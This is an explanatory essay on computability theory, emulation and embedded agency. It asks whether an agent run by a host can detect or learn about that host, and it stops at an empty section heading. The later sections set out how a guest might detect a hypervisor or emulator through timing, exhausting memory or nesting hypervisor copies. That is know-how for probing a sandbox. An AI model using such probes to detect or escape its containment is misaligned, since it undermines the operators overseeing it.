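# Emulated and Embedded Agents: What a Bounded Reasoner Can Know About the System That Runs It

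## What are emulation, embedding and bounded resources?

In emulation, one computing system runs another system's program. A laptop can run a game written for a 1980s console, even though it lacks the console's chips, because software on the laptop carries out the steps the console would have taken. If a reasoning agent is a program, some larger system could run it in the same way, and the agent might be unable to notice. Computability theory, logic, computer security and epistemology all bear on what such an agent could still find out about itself and whatever runs it. The basic concepts go back to a 1936 paper.

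### Programs as strings

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wanted to give "calculating by rule" a precise meaning. He described a device, now called a Turing machine, that has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or nothing. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The complete list of these rules is the machine's program. For example, a machine can print 0 and 1 alternately forever with two rules. In state 1, it prints 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2, it prints 1, moves right and enters state 1.

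Because the list of rules is finite, one can write it as a finite string. Turing did this with seven symbols and then replaced each symbol with a digit, which gave every machine its own whole number. His four-state version of the alternating machine has a 47-digit number starting 3133253117. One program can therefore take another as data and copy, compare or run it.

Turing's universal machine carries it out. Its tape holds the string for some machine M and, after a double colon, a record of everything on M's tape, the square M is scanning, and M's state. Turing called such a record a "complete configuration". The universal machine marks the state and scanned symbol in the latest record, searches M's rules for the one that begins with that pair, and writes a new record at the end of the tape with that rule's change made. Then it starts again. If M's string is replaced with another machine's,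 the same universal machine behaves like that machine instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that the whole procedure reduces to finding, marking, comparing, copying and erasing symbols.

A host is a system that carries out an emulation, and the universal machine is the model case. A guest is the program or agent that the host runs, in this case M. A program's trace is the ordered sequence of its internal states and inputs, so the records on the universal machine's tape are M's complete trace. Substrate is a broader term for whatever carries out an agent's steps, physically or computationally. A guest's substrate is its host, which has its own substrate, and the series presumably ends in physics.

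### What counts as the same run

An emulation is faithful if the guest's trace is the one it would have on the machine it assumes it runs on. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a closely related idea a mathematical form that fits physical systems as well as Turing machines. Let g be the rule by which guest states evolve, and f the rule for host states. An encoding φ assigns to each guest state y a set of host states, and no host state belongs to two of these sets. The host emulates the guest if, for every y and all times t and t′,

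f(t, t′, φ(y)) ⊆ φ(g(t, t′, y)).

If the host starts in any state that represents y and runs from t to t′, it ends in a state that represents what y would have become. The encoding assigns a set of host states to each guest state because many details of the host make no difference to the guest, such as the temperature of a chip that holds the same two bits whether it is warm or cool.

This definition is too broad. An encoding could do the guest's computation in advance, so that the host's initial state already contained the answer and the host had nothing left to compute. Wolpert and Korbel suggest allowing only encodings and decodings that can be computed reasonably fast. Some such limit is needed, since they also argue that many physical systems perform infinitely many different computations if any decoding is allowed.

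Weaker kinds of match than emulation are common. Mathematicians have constructed fluid flows in which a streamline enters a certain region if and only if a given universal Turing machine halts. Wolpert and Korbel do not count this as emulation, because the construction does not map the machine's intermediate states to states of the fluid. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) describes a similar divide among physicists. David Deutsch's "perfect simulation" requires only that inputs and outputs agree, whereas Richard Feynman wanted a computer that does exactly what nature does. Approximate modelling, such as solving a differential equation numerically, is a weaker standard than either. These differences matter for an agent because its reasoning takes place in the intermediate states. A vast table of stored replies might answer every question as the agent would without containing any of its reasoning.

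Engineers define "emulation" and "simulation" in different ways. In *MGSim* (2013), a paper on tools for designing processors, emulators reproduce a machine's concrete behaviour, while simulators reproduce abstract models of it. *The Dos and Don'ts of Industrial Network Simulation* (2019) defines simulation as mimicking a system's states and emulation as reproducing its behaviour, which nearly reverses the sense that faithful emulation needs. *Quantum Network Simulation and Emulation* (2026) adds the condition that an emulator must keep up with the original in real time.

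Faithful emulation has no such condition, as a small example shows. A counter with two bits of memory starts at 00 and passes through 01 and 10 to 11. It can run natively, on hardware that makes one change per step, or under an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions one at a time and carries them out. The interpreter might spend ten of its own steps on each change, on tasks such as fetching the instruction, reading the bits, working out the next value and writing it back.

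| Counter's state | Guest steps so far | Host steps, native run | Host steps, interpreted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Guest time is the number of steps as the emulated program counts them, and host time is the number as the system running it counts them. The counter's trace and its guest time are the same in both runs. If the counter also kept a tally of its own steps, the tally would read 3 at the end either way. The host could even stop for a year after its fourteenth step without adding a state to the guest's trace or removing one. Wolpert and Korbel's formula uses a single clock for both systems, but they remark that one could let the two times differ by some function. Here the function is multiplication by ten. (Ten is an arbitrary figure; the real cost of emulation depends on the host and the guest.)

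The counter is a simple case because it takes no input. If an agent reads a clock, the readings are part of its trace, so a faithful host would have to deliver the readings that the agent's assumed machine would have delivered, however long the work really took.

### Limits of time and memory, and limits of another kind

A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that without these idealisations, a function might count as uncomputable merely because the tape ran out. But some functions that are computable in theory can't be computed in practice, and some may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. An agent is bounded if it has a finite limit on its computing steps and memory. Every actual computer is bounded in this sense, and it seems safe to say that every person is too. A bounded agent will leave many questions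 unanswered even though their answers are computable.

Other questions would defeat it even with unlimited time. The best known is the halting problem, which asks for one procedure that takes any program and any input and always says correctly whether the program will eventually stop. No such procedure exists. Suppose that one did, and call it H. From H one could easily build a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to learn whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite: D loops for ever if H's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "does not halt". Now give D its own text. It halts if and only if it does not halt. Since D is trivial to build once H is available, H cannot exist. (Turing's own version concerned a neighbouring question, whether a machine will go on printing digits for ever.)

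Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Suppose someone had a perfect test for programs that square their input. To learn whether program P halts on input i, they could write a new program that first runs P on i, discards the result, and then squares whatever number it receives. The new program squares numbers exactly if P halts on i, so the test would solve the halting problem. The same argument rules out any general test of whether two programs compute the same function. The theorem does not cover whether a program's text contains a certain instruction, which one can check by reading the text.

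Both theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about *all* programs, but neither shows that the behaviour of any particular program is unknowable. The alternating machine above, for example, clearly never halts, because each of its two rules leads to the other. For any one program and input, some procedure trivially gives the right answer about halting, since either "always say yes" or "always say no" is correct, but the difficulty is knowing which. Programmers routinely avoid the general problem by writing in restricted forms that a machine can check, or by supplying a proof along with the program. An agent that wonders what its own program will do is asking about one program, so the halting problem alone does not rule out an answer.

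Both kinds of limit affect what it means to call a host "more powerful" than its guest. Usually the phrase means that the host has more time and memory, which can be a considerable advantage. A guest with n bits of memory (including its place in the program) and no input has at most 2ⁿ states, so within 2ⁿ steps it either halts or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. An ordinary machine with somewhat more memory can therefore decide, in principle, whether the guest halts by running it for 2ⁿ steps and counting them. For a guest with 300 bits, this takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, which is infeasible in practice.

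"More powerful" may also mean able to compute what no Turing machine can. In 1939 Turing studied oracle machines, which can consult a source of answers to some question that ordinary machines cannot settle, such as the halting problem. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the resulting hierarchy. Machines of type B can tell whether machines of type A halt, type C can do so for both A and B, and ordinarily no type can do so for itself. Whether physics permits such machines is an empirical question. *Hypercomputation* treats the limit on what Turing machines can compute as a constraint that the universe may or may not obey, and according to *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), nobody has shown that any of the proposed devices could physically be built. Emulation does not require such devices, because the universal machine is itself an ordinary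 Turing machine.

### Agents outside and inside their world

Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two pictures to explain what this leaves out. In one, a character called Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what each one would do. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call an agent dualistic if, like Alexei, it stands outside its world and interacts with it through fixed inputs and outputs. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an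 ideal learner.

The other picture shows Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function to feed with inputs, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can improve or damage her own workings, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These features make her an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the features are connected. For instance, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear where her outputs end.

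MIRI argues that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include the agent in full detail, and that an agent "can't fit inside its own head". But a short description can have consequences that no bounded agent will ever work out, and MIRI allows in the same text that an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world and still be unable to work out most of what follows from them.

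A guest is embedded in its host whether or not it looks that way from within. The host might give it a screen and controller, so that its situation resembles Alexei's, but its memory is still part of the host's memory and can be altered like any other part. Embedding does not require a host, since a person whose brain runs only on ordinary physics is as embedded as Emmy.

An agent in this position can reach four kinds of conclusions, which depend on its substrate in different ways. Some are about mathematics, for example that 17 is prime. Some are about its own program and state, such as that its counter stands at 11 or that the routine it has just begun will finish. Others are about time and cost, such as how long a step took or how much machinery it used. The counter example already suggests that the agent may be unable to know these, since the difference between 3 and 30 appears nowhere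 in the guest's trace. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) goes further and describes a set of "simulation properties", facts about how an AI is being simulated, which it claims the AI cannot compute without querying the machine that simulates it. The remaining conclusions are about the world outside the agent, including whether there is a host at all. The agent needs inputs to reach these, and a guest receives its inputs through the host.

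## When can one system emulate another, or itself?

The interpreter's factor of ten in the counter example was arbitrary, but for Turing machines the overhead of emulation has a proven, fairly modest bound.

### The price in time and memory

In 1966 F. C. Hennie and Richard Stearns showed that one universal machine can run T steps of any guest in at most C × T × log₂ T steps of its own. The constant C depends on the guest's alphabet and its number of states and tapes, but not on the length of its input.

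The logarithmic factor comes from running a guest with many tapes on a host with few. Suppose the guest has ten tapes, each with its own independently moving head. The host has to store all ten on a tape of its own, where the ten squares it needs next may be far apart. If it moved its head between them at every guest step, a run of T guest steps could take on the order of T² host steps. Hennie and Stearns's host instead keeps the ten squares together and shifts the contents of each guest tape past them. It divides each guest tape into zones that double in size with distance and leaves some room free in every zone, so that most shifts disturb only the small zones nearby. A zone of about 2ⁱ squares needs rearranging at most about once every 2ⁱ guest steps, and each rearrangement takes a number of host steps proportional to 2ⁱ. Over the whole run, each zone therefore takes on the order of T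 steps to maintain, and there are about log₂ T zones, so the total is on the order of T log T.

For a guest that takes 10¹² steps, log₂ T is about 40, so the host needs at most about 4 × 10¹³ steps times C. If both machines took a billion steps a second, emulating a 17-minute run would take up to about 11 hours, before multiplying by C. The memory overhead is smaller, since a host needs only a constant multiple of the squares its guest uses. A host whose design resembles the guest's may do better than the time bound, as the interpreter did with its fixed factor of ten.

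Extra time also lets a machine solve more problems. Juris Hartmanis and Stearns proved this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which Hennie and Stearns sharpened a year later. For any reasonable time limit f(n), where n is the length of the input, there are yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve in time of order f(n) log f(n) but no machine can solve in time that grows more slowly than f(n).

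The proof resembles the argument about program D, with a deadline added. The question is whether a program M answers "yes" to an input x within f(n) steps, which a host can determine by running M and counting. Suppose a program K could determine this for every M and x, and finished within f(n) steps whenever x was M's own text. K could then be used to build a program J that takes a program's text, runs K to check whether that program answers "yes" to its own text in time, and returns the opposite answer. J would also finish within f(n) steps, ignoring some bookkeeping. Suppose J is given its own text. If K outputs that J answers "yes" in time, J answers "no", and if K outputs that it doesn't, J answers "yes". K is wrong in both cases, so no such K exists.

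A host with time to spare can therefore work out what programs do before a deadline, which no program working to the same deadline could do in general. But the host has no general shortcut, so to learn what an arbitrary guest does in a trillion steps, it more or less has to run the guest. Particular guests can be much easier to predict. For example, we can tell which digit the alternating machine will print last without running it for a trillion steps. The theorem also compares rates of growth over inputs of every length, so it does not put any single question out of a guest's reach. A guest could answer any finite list of questions from a stored table.

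### One universe inside another

A host that runs an agent as part of a world has to supply the world too. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024, revised March 2026), Wolpert works out when a computer in one universe can calculate the history of another.

Each of his universes consists of a computer and its environment. The computer's memory contains a finite string of bits and can grow by any finite amount, any number of times. The environment includes everything outside the computer, such as the people who operate it, and has a finite number of possible states. Time passes in steps. If the environment starts in state w and the computer in state n, the evolution function g(t, w, n) gives the state of both after t steps. A "universe" in this sense may be only part of a real one, described in limited detail.

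A universe V simulates a universe V′ if, for every starting state of V′ and every length of time Δt, there is a way to start V so that its computer eventually contains a full description of V′ at time Δt and then stops changing. Wolpert normally also requires a computable rule that gives V's starting state and the time by which the computer finishes.

This relation is looser than faithful emulation because V's computer must reach the right final state but need not pass through states corresponding to the earlier moments of V′. A stricter version requires the computer to produce the states of V′ at each of a list of times. The definition also requires only that some starting state of V lead to the right answer. From other starting states, V's inhabitants may overwrite the program or switch off the computer before it finishes.

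Two conditions determine which universes can simulate which. The physical Church–Turing thesis holds for a universe if its evolution function is computable, so that a Turing machine could work out the universe's state at any later time from its starting state. The reverse physical Church–Turing thesis holds if a computer inside the universe can run every Turing machine. For each machine and each input on which it halts, some starting state of the universe must lead that computer to contain the machine's output. Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets either condition, and he notes that cosmology might prevent it from meeting the second.

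His simulation lemma connects the two theses. If V satisfies the reverse thesis and V′ satisfies the thesis itself, V can simulate V′. Because V′ has a computable evolution function, some Turing machine takes a starting state of V′ and a length of time and outputs the resulting state. V can run every Turing machine, so it can run this one. If V starts with its computer set to run that machine on the chosen starting state and time, the computer will halt with a description of the resulting state in its memory.

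The argument does not require the two universes to have similar laws. V needs only a computer that can run the one machine for V′, not a universal computer. But the lemma does not limit how long V takes, so a simulation that exists in this mathematical sense might be hopelessly slow.

The people who run a simulation might also be unable to read it. With fully homomorphic encryption, a computer can run a program on encrypted data and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. Wolpert points out that a universe run this way would look like noise to an operator who had lost the key, although the simulation would still be perfectly accurate. This is a problem for the limit on slow decodings that he and Korbel suggested. Recovering the guest's states is fast with the key but would take an enormous amount of work without it, so under that limit the guest's existence would depend on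 whether somebody kept the key, which seems odd.

### A program that contains its own text

V and V′ could also be the same universe, but then the simulation lemma is not enough. To simulate its own universe, a computer needs that universe's starting state. That state includes the computer's program, so the program would apparently have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

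Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem gets around this. A sentence can show how it works:

*Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who obeys the sentence writes the same sentence again. It contains one copy of its first half, which the person following the instruction writes out twice, once plainly and once in quotation marks, so no infinite series of descriptions is needed. Programmers have written self-printing programs in the same way in most programming languages.

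Kleene's theorem extends this from printing to any computation. For any computable function Q(x, y), there is a program e that outputs Q(x, e) for every input x. A programmer can therefore write a program as though it already had access to its own complete text.

The proof first defines S(t), for any program t that takes two inputs, as the program made by filling in t's first input with t's own text. Producing S(t) from t is simple text editing, so S is computable. Next, let k be a program that takes inputs t and x and outputs Q(x, S(t)). Finally, let e be S(k), which is k with its own text filled in as its first input. Running e on x is the same as running k on the inputs k and x, so the output is Q(x, S(k)), which is Q(x, e).

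The self-printing program is the case in which Q(x, y) is y. In the sentence above, the part before the quotation corresponds to k, and the quotation is the text filled in. The program gets its text without inspecting its own memory or needing the host to supply it.

### A computer that simulates its own universe

Wolpert applies Kleene's theorem to the evolution function. His self-simulation lemma requires the universe to satisfy the physical Church–Turing thesis and a stricter form of the reverse thesis, in which the computer starts with only a program and gets its data from the environment once the universe is running.

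1. Choose a length of time Δt. Let Q(w, n) be the state of the entire universe, computer included, Δt steps after the environment starts in state w and the computer starts with program n.
2. Q is computable, because the universe satisfies the physical Church–Turing thesis.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is a program n* that outputs Q(w, n*) for every w.
4. Start the universe with n* in the computer and the environment in any state w. By the reverse thesis, the computer runs n* on w and halts with Q(w, n*) in its memory.

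The universe in step 4 began with environment w and program n*, and Q(w, n*) is the state at Δt of a universe that began that way. The computer has therefore worked out the state of its own universe, including itself. The same n* works for every starting state of the environment. A different Δt generally requires a different program, but a procedure that always halts can find that program from Δt and the evolution function.

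Step 4 leaves open when the computer finishes. Wolpert proves that it must finish later than Δt, as long as the environment has more than one possible state. Suppose it finished at Δt or earlier. A computer that has finished keeps its answer, so at Δt the answer would be the contents of its memory. But the answer has to describe both the environment at Δt and the computer's memory at Δt. Writing w′ and n′ for these two states, and ⟨w′, n′⟩ for the string that encodes them as a pair,

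n′ = ⟨w′, n′⟩.

The memory would have to be a string that encodes a pair whose second member is the string itself. If the encoding of a pair is always longer than its second member, no finite string can do this, so the computer must finish after Δt.

Wolpert assumes only that encodings never get shorter as their contents grow, but the proof requires them to get strictly longer. Ordinary encodings meet this stricter condition. For example, one can put a self-delimiting code for w′, at least one bit long, in front of n′. The gap looks like a slip in stating the assumptions and doesn't undermine the result.

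A self-simulation therefore describes the past by the time anyone can read it, so an agent cannot use one to learn its next state in full detail before reaching it. Rougher forecasts are still possible, just as one can tell that the alternating machine never halts without listing all its future states. The delay need not grow steadily with Δt. Each Δt has its own program, so the program for a later moment may finish sooner than the one for an earlier moment, provided each finishes after the moment it describes.

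This may be less of an achievement than it sounds, because Wolpert himself gives examples of what he calls cheating. In the simplest, the computer sits idle until Δt, and then someone copies the state of the environment into its memory. The computer now holds the state of its universe without having simulated anything. Cutting the computer off from the environment after the first few steps rules this out, but a subtler trick still works. The computer copies the environment's starting state, is sealed off, and does nothing but count until the counter reaches Δt. It can then easily describe its own state at Δt, because it was only counting and the count at that moment is known. Next it computes the environment's state at Δt from the copy it made at the start, and some time later its memory contains the full state of the universe at Δt.

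The counting computer fully satisfies the lemma. Wolpert notes that it can repeat the process in short rounds, each time working out the state its universe had at the end of the previous round, while its record grows longer. This looks less like cheating, but it relies on the same principle, that a machine can describe its own past state if that state was simple enough to write down and the machine has somewhere to write it.

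Wolpert argues that people who ran a self-simulation could equally be the people inside it, and that there would be an infinite series of nested copies. The example of the counting computer suggests that the lemma alone does not imply this. When that computer computes what became of the environment, it may well simulate the lives of the people there once. But when the simulation reaches Δt, the simulated computer has only counted, so there is no second simulation inside the first. The lemma guarantees only that some program gives the right output, so establishing an infinite series would require an argument about particular programs.

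Wolpert argues from Rice's theorem that if the environment may have infinitely many states, no procedure can decide for every universe whether that universe can simulate itself. He also argues that no procedure can always tell whether a self-simulation that has been accurate so far will stay accurate.

### What a fixed memory can hold

The self-simulation lemma depends on memory that can always grow. Real computers have a fixed amount unless somebody adds more, and a simple counting argument shows that a computer with fixed memory cannot completely simulate itself.

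A computer with m bits of memory, including the space for its program and working notes, has 2ᵐ possible states. If its surroundings can be described with e bits, the computer and surroundings together have 2ᵐ⁺ᵉ possible states. When e is at least 1, there are more joint states than memory states, so at least two joint states must leave the memory in the same state. For example, with three bits of memory and one bit of surroundings, 16 joint states must share 8 memory states.

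Waiting to record an earlier moment doesn't help, because the joint state was just as large then. Compression can help in lucky cases, such as when most of the memory was blank, but no compression method can give 16 situations different records when only 8 records are available. The counting computer avoids the problem because its memory is larger at the end than it was at Δt. A fixed-memory machine can still store an incomplete summary of itself and its surroundings.

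It is also hard to say where the extra memory would come from. Wolpert sketches how part of our universe might fit his framework: a region of space with infinitely many accessible degrees of freedom, isolated from everything else and following deterministic classical laws. A laptop in a sealed room does not qualify, and neither does one that keeps receiving memory from outside, unless the description includes the source of that memory. If chance events affect the environment, its starting state does not determine its later state, so the lemma does not apply as it stands. Wolpert leaves open whether the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which forbids exact copying of an unknown quantum state, would make self-simulation impossible.

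The bit count also bears on a common objection to simulations within simulations, which is that each level must have less computing power than the level above, so the series soon reaches a level too weak to simulate anything. Wolpert, who cites the physicist Sean Carroll for this argument, replies that the self-simulation lemma refutes its starting assumption. He is right for computers with unlimited memory. But if every level has a fixed amount of memory, a complete simulation of a world must be smaller than the world whose computer runs it, so the objection mostly holds.

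Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, reach a similar conclusion from physics. They argue that an accurate simulation of a universe becomes more complex as the universe's entropy rises. If the computer is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws, it will eventually run out of resources. Every simulation nested inside that one would then stop too, unless an outside programmer intervened or was not bound by those laws. The counting argument supports them when the aim is to reproduce, in full detail, a universe as large as the computer's own. It does not rule out the ordinary case, in which a host runs something smaller than itself, as when a laptop with memory to spare runs a 1980s console game.

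### Predicting one's own answer

In 2008 Wolpert proved a limit on what a device can work out about its own world that holds regardless of the laws of physics or the device's memory and computing power. He treated anything that predicts, observes or remembers as a device with a setup and a conclusion. The setup is whatever one arranges to ask the device a question, and the conclusion is its "yes" or "no" answer. Both are facts about the world that contains the device. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about its value, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion.

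The device can't correctly answer whether its own conclusion will be "no". If it concludes "yes", its conclusion was not "no", so it is wrong. If it concludes "no", its conclusion was "no", so the correct answer was "yes". No setup can guarantee a correct answer, so every device of this kind has at least one fact about its own world that it can't infer.

The problem remains with two devices. Suppose we can set them up independently and each can infer the other's conclusion. Then we can set up the first device so that its conclusion always matches the second's, and set up the second so that its conclusion is always the opposite of the first's. If we do both at once, the two conclusions must be both the same and different, which is impossible. So at most one of the two devices can infer the other, even in a world with simple deterministic laws.

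Self-simulation is compatible with this limit because the computer describes the memory it had at an earlier moment, before its answer existed. The 2008 result concerns a device that must be right about the conclusion it is giving.

### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

None of the limits so far rules out one universe simulating a different one. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that nothing could simulate our universe, and call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

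Faizal and colleagues start from a future theory of quantum gravity, which they treat as a formal system, meaning a finite list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. They assume that the system is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem then implies that some true statements in the system's language cannot be proved in it. They also use Alfred Tarski's theorem that such a system cannot define truth for its own language, and a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about the complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. They suggest that the unprovable truths include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.

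To account for these facts, they add to the theory a "truth predicate" that no algorithm could generate, and propose that something in nature corresponds to it. They cite J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose in support, who argued that human mathematicians can recognise truths beyond the reach of any formal system. A simulation is an algorithm, so on this view it could reproduce only the computable part of physics.

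Evan Redden's *Provability vs. Execution* replies that the argument confuses what a system can prove with what it can carry out. He illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules about their neighbours. The Game of Life can imitate any Turing machine, so no procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still compute each successive generation of any finite pattern without determining whether the pattern will settle. On Redden's account, undecidability would prevent a simulation only if the universe had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next.

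Redden describes his paper as a personal research project, but Turing's universal machine independently supports his argument that a process can be emulated even when some questions about it are undecidable. The universal machine can run every Turing machine step by step, including those whose halting a given formal system can neither prove nor disprove.

The same reply applies to the physical examples. Faizal and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum system of a certain kind, whether there is an energy gap above its lowest state, and a similar result about whether systems settle into thermal equilibrium. Both results concern behaviour in the limit of infinite size or time, as does the question of whether a Game of Life pattern ever settles. Neither shows that the next state of a finite system is uncomputable. Faizal and colleagues also read too much into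 Chaitin's theorem when they take every sufficiently complex sentence to be undecidable, because the theorem concerns proofs that a particular string is complex. For example, a sentence stating that some enormous random number equals itself is very complex but trivial to prove.

The theory proposed by Faizal and colleagues includes a truth predicate, which makes physical processes depend on facts that no algorithm can produce. If any process did depend on such facts, a Turing machine could not simulate it, and they would be right about such machines. But their theory assumes this dependence, which does not follow from Gödel's theorem. Evidence for it would have to come from physics, for instance from an experiment in which matter reliably solved a problem that no Turing machine can solve. They appeal to Penrose's proposal that the collapse of quantum states is uncomputable, but that proposal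 remains speculative.

That discovery would show that our universe cannot run on a Turing-equivalent computer, but it would not rule out simulation by a more powerful host, such as an oracle machine. Wolpert states that his analysis does not cover universes with computers more powerful than Turing machines.

The argument matters even less for a bounded agent. To emulate one, a host only has to carry out the agent's steps and supply its inputs. It does not have to reproduce black holes exactly, or simulate the universe at all, unless the agent's inputs depend on them. Whether the agent could notice what the host left out is a separate question.

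## Can an agent tell that it is being emulated?

An agent that suspected it had a host could time its own calculations, look for errors in its arithmetic, or search its surroundings for physical irregularities. None of these tests can work if the host is faithful. The proof is short, but it assumes a lot about the host.

### Identical traces give identical verdicts

Suppose an agent runs a test that ends in one of two verdicts, "emulated" or "native", where native means that the agent runs directly on the machine it assumes it runs on. Compare a native run with a run under a faithful host. The agent starts in the same state both times. Its program determines each new state from the previous state and the latest input, so as long as the inputs match, the states match as well. The verdict is one of these states, so it is also the same. In other words, whatever the agent works out is some function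 f of its trace, and when two traces are equal,

f(trace under the host) = f(trace on the native machine).

If a test correctly returns "emulated" under the host, it also returns "emulated", incorrectly, on the native machine. A longer or more ingenious test makes no difference, because its measurements and intermediate notes are also part of the trace that the host reproduces. Adding coin tosses doesn't help either, because the agent receives the results as inputs, and a faithful host supplies them with the same probabilities as the native machine. If the test returns "emulated" in 90% of runs under the host, it does so in 90% of native runs.

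The proof requires the host to control every input, including every clock. If the agent received even one reading that the host did not control, that reading could differ between the two runs, and then the traces would differ too. The host must also know what the assumed machine would have done, including any hardware faults it would have had. If the agent acts on its surroundings, the host must supply the responses those actions would have produced, either by modeling the surroundings or by passing the actions on to something real and hiding the delay.

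Faithful emulation is defined as producing an identical trace, so the proof adds little to the definition. It is harder to determine whether any host can meet that definition.

### What a guest can compute about its host

Blake Wilson, Ethan Dickey, Vaishnavi Iyer and Sabre Kais, in *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability*, consider emulation from the guest's side. Their host is a Turing machine whose tape has three parts: the guest's program, the guest's tape, and a scrap area that the guest can't reach. The host computes the guest's next state in the scrap area and copies the result to the guest's tape. The guest's clock advances by one only after this copy, so the guest has no state corresponding to the host's intermediate steps.

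A "simulation property" is any non-constant function of the host's tape during such an interval. Examples are the number of host steps per guest step, the amount of tape the host uses, and the order in which the host writes its changes onto the guest's tape. The host may write these changes one at a time, even though they all happen at once for the guest.

Wilson and colleagues claim that no guest can compute a simulation property unless the host supplies the answer. Their proof is that the guest would need to read the host's tape during an interval in which the guest takes no steps, which is impossible.

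They call this problem "undecidable in the same sense as the Halting problem", which is too strong. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, even given the full program and its input. Here the algorithm is trivial, since the host only has to count its own steps, but the guest lacks the data. An oracle for the halting problem would not help the guest, but a single number from the host would be enough.

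The proof also has a gap, because a guest can know a fact about its host without being able to read the host. Suppose the two-bit counter from earlier runs under an interpreter that takes ten steps for each change. If the counter's program always printed "10" as the number of host steps per guest step, it would be right. The identical-trace argument closes this gap. The counter has the same trace when it runs natively, where the correct answer is 1, so no program can be right in both runs. The theorem should therefore state that no guest can compute these properties *for every possible host*. A guest that already knew how its host worked could calculate the number of host steps per guest step, as we did for the interpreter.

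Wilson and colleagues also consider a host that saves computation by approximating. If the guest knows the exact input to a calculation and has the resources to repeat it, it can detect the approximation by comparing the results. If it knows the input only roughly, the host can approximate to some extent without being detected. Suppose the guest has measured the side of a square field as between 4.9 and 5.1 metres, and is then given a figure for the field's area. Any figure from 24.01 to 26.01 square metres fits what it knows, so it can't tell whether the host calculated the area exactly or approximated it.

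This result covers a single measurement. An agent that measured thousands of fields might average out its own errors and notice that the areas were slightly too large, unless the host kept its approximations consistent with each other. But Wilson and colleagues reasonably reply that agents learn the laws of their world by observing it, so an agent that had only ever seen the approximation would take it for the law.

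### A perfect hypervisor

A hypervisor is software that lets one computer run several operating systems, each as though it had a machine to itself. Guri (2025), in *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor*, proved two theorems about an ideal one. Let T_M(P, n) be the number of clock ticks that program P takes to complete n operations on the bare machine M, and T_H(P, n) the number it takes under hypervisor H. Guri calls H perfect if every program has the same observable states and outputs at every step as on the bare machine, and if

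T_H(P, n) = T_M(P, n) for every P and n.

The first theorem is that no guest could detect a perfect hypervisor. The proof is the identical-trace argument again, with the timings included in the trace. The second theorem is that no machine with finite resources can run such a hypervisor.

The second proof relies on nesting. A hypervisor is a program, so a guest can start a second copy of it, then a third copy inside the second, and so on. Every copy needs at least some minimum amount of memory. For illustration, if the machine has 16 gigabytes and each copy needs 64 megabytes, at most 256 copies fit. Now suppose the guest is already running under one copy. If the hypervisor is perfect, the guest must be able to do everything it could do on the bare machine, including starting 256 copies, which would make 257 in total. Either the last copy fails to start, which the guest can observe, or the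 hypervisor hides the shortage, for example by compressing its memory, and the extra work takes time. (In Guri's own wording, the guest meets an error that real hardware would not produce. Real hardware would produce it too, but one copy later.)

A guest can detect even a single layer of emulation if it has been told that it has all of the machine's memory. The hypervisor occupies some of that memory, so a guest that tries to use all of it will find some missing. A similar counting argument shows that a computer with fixed memory cannot completely simulate itself.

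The theorem therefore applies to a host that is meant to give its guest a machine identical to the one the host runs on. It doesn't rule out a host with 64 gigabytes of memory that gives its guest a machine with 16. The guest can start copies of the hypervisor until the 16 gigabytes run out, and the next copy will fail exactly as it would on a real machine of that size.

Zero overhead is also more than undetectability requires. The host only has to supply the right clock readings, and a fast enough host doesn't have to adjust them. If a laptop runs a billion steps a second and the processor it emulates ran a million, the laptop can spend a hundred steps on each emulated step and still be idle nine-tenths of the time.

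Guri extends the impossibility result to emulators and every other software layer between a program and the hardware, arguing that each must either cause measurable overhead or change the program's behaviour. But the program itself may be unable to measure that overhead. The owner of a laptop running a console emulator can measure it, while the game can't if its clock is right.

### What engineers found

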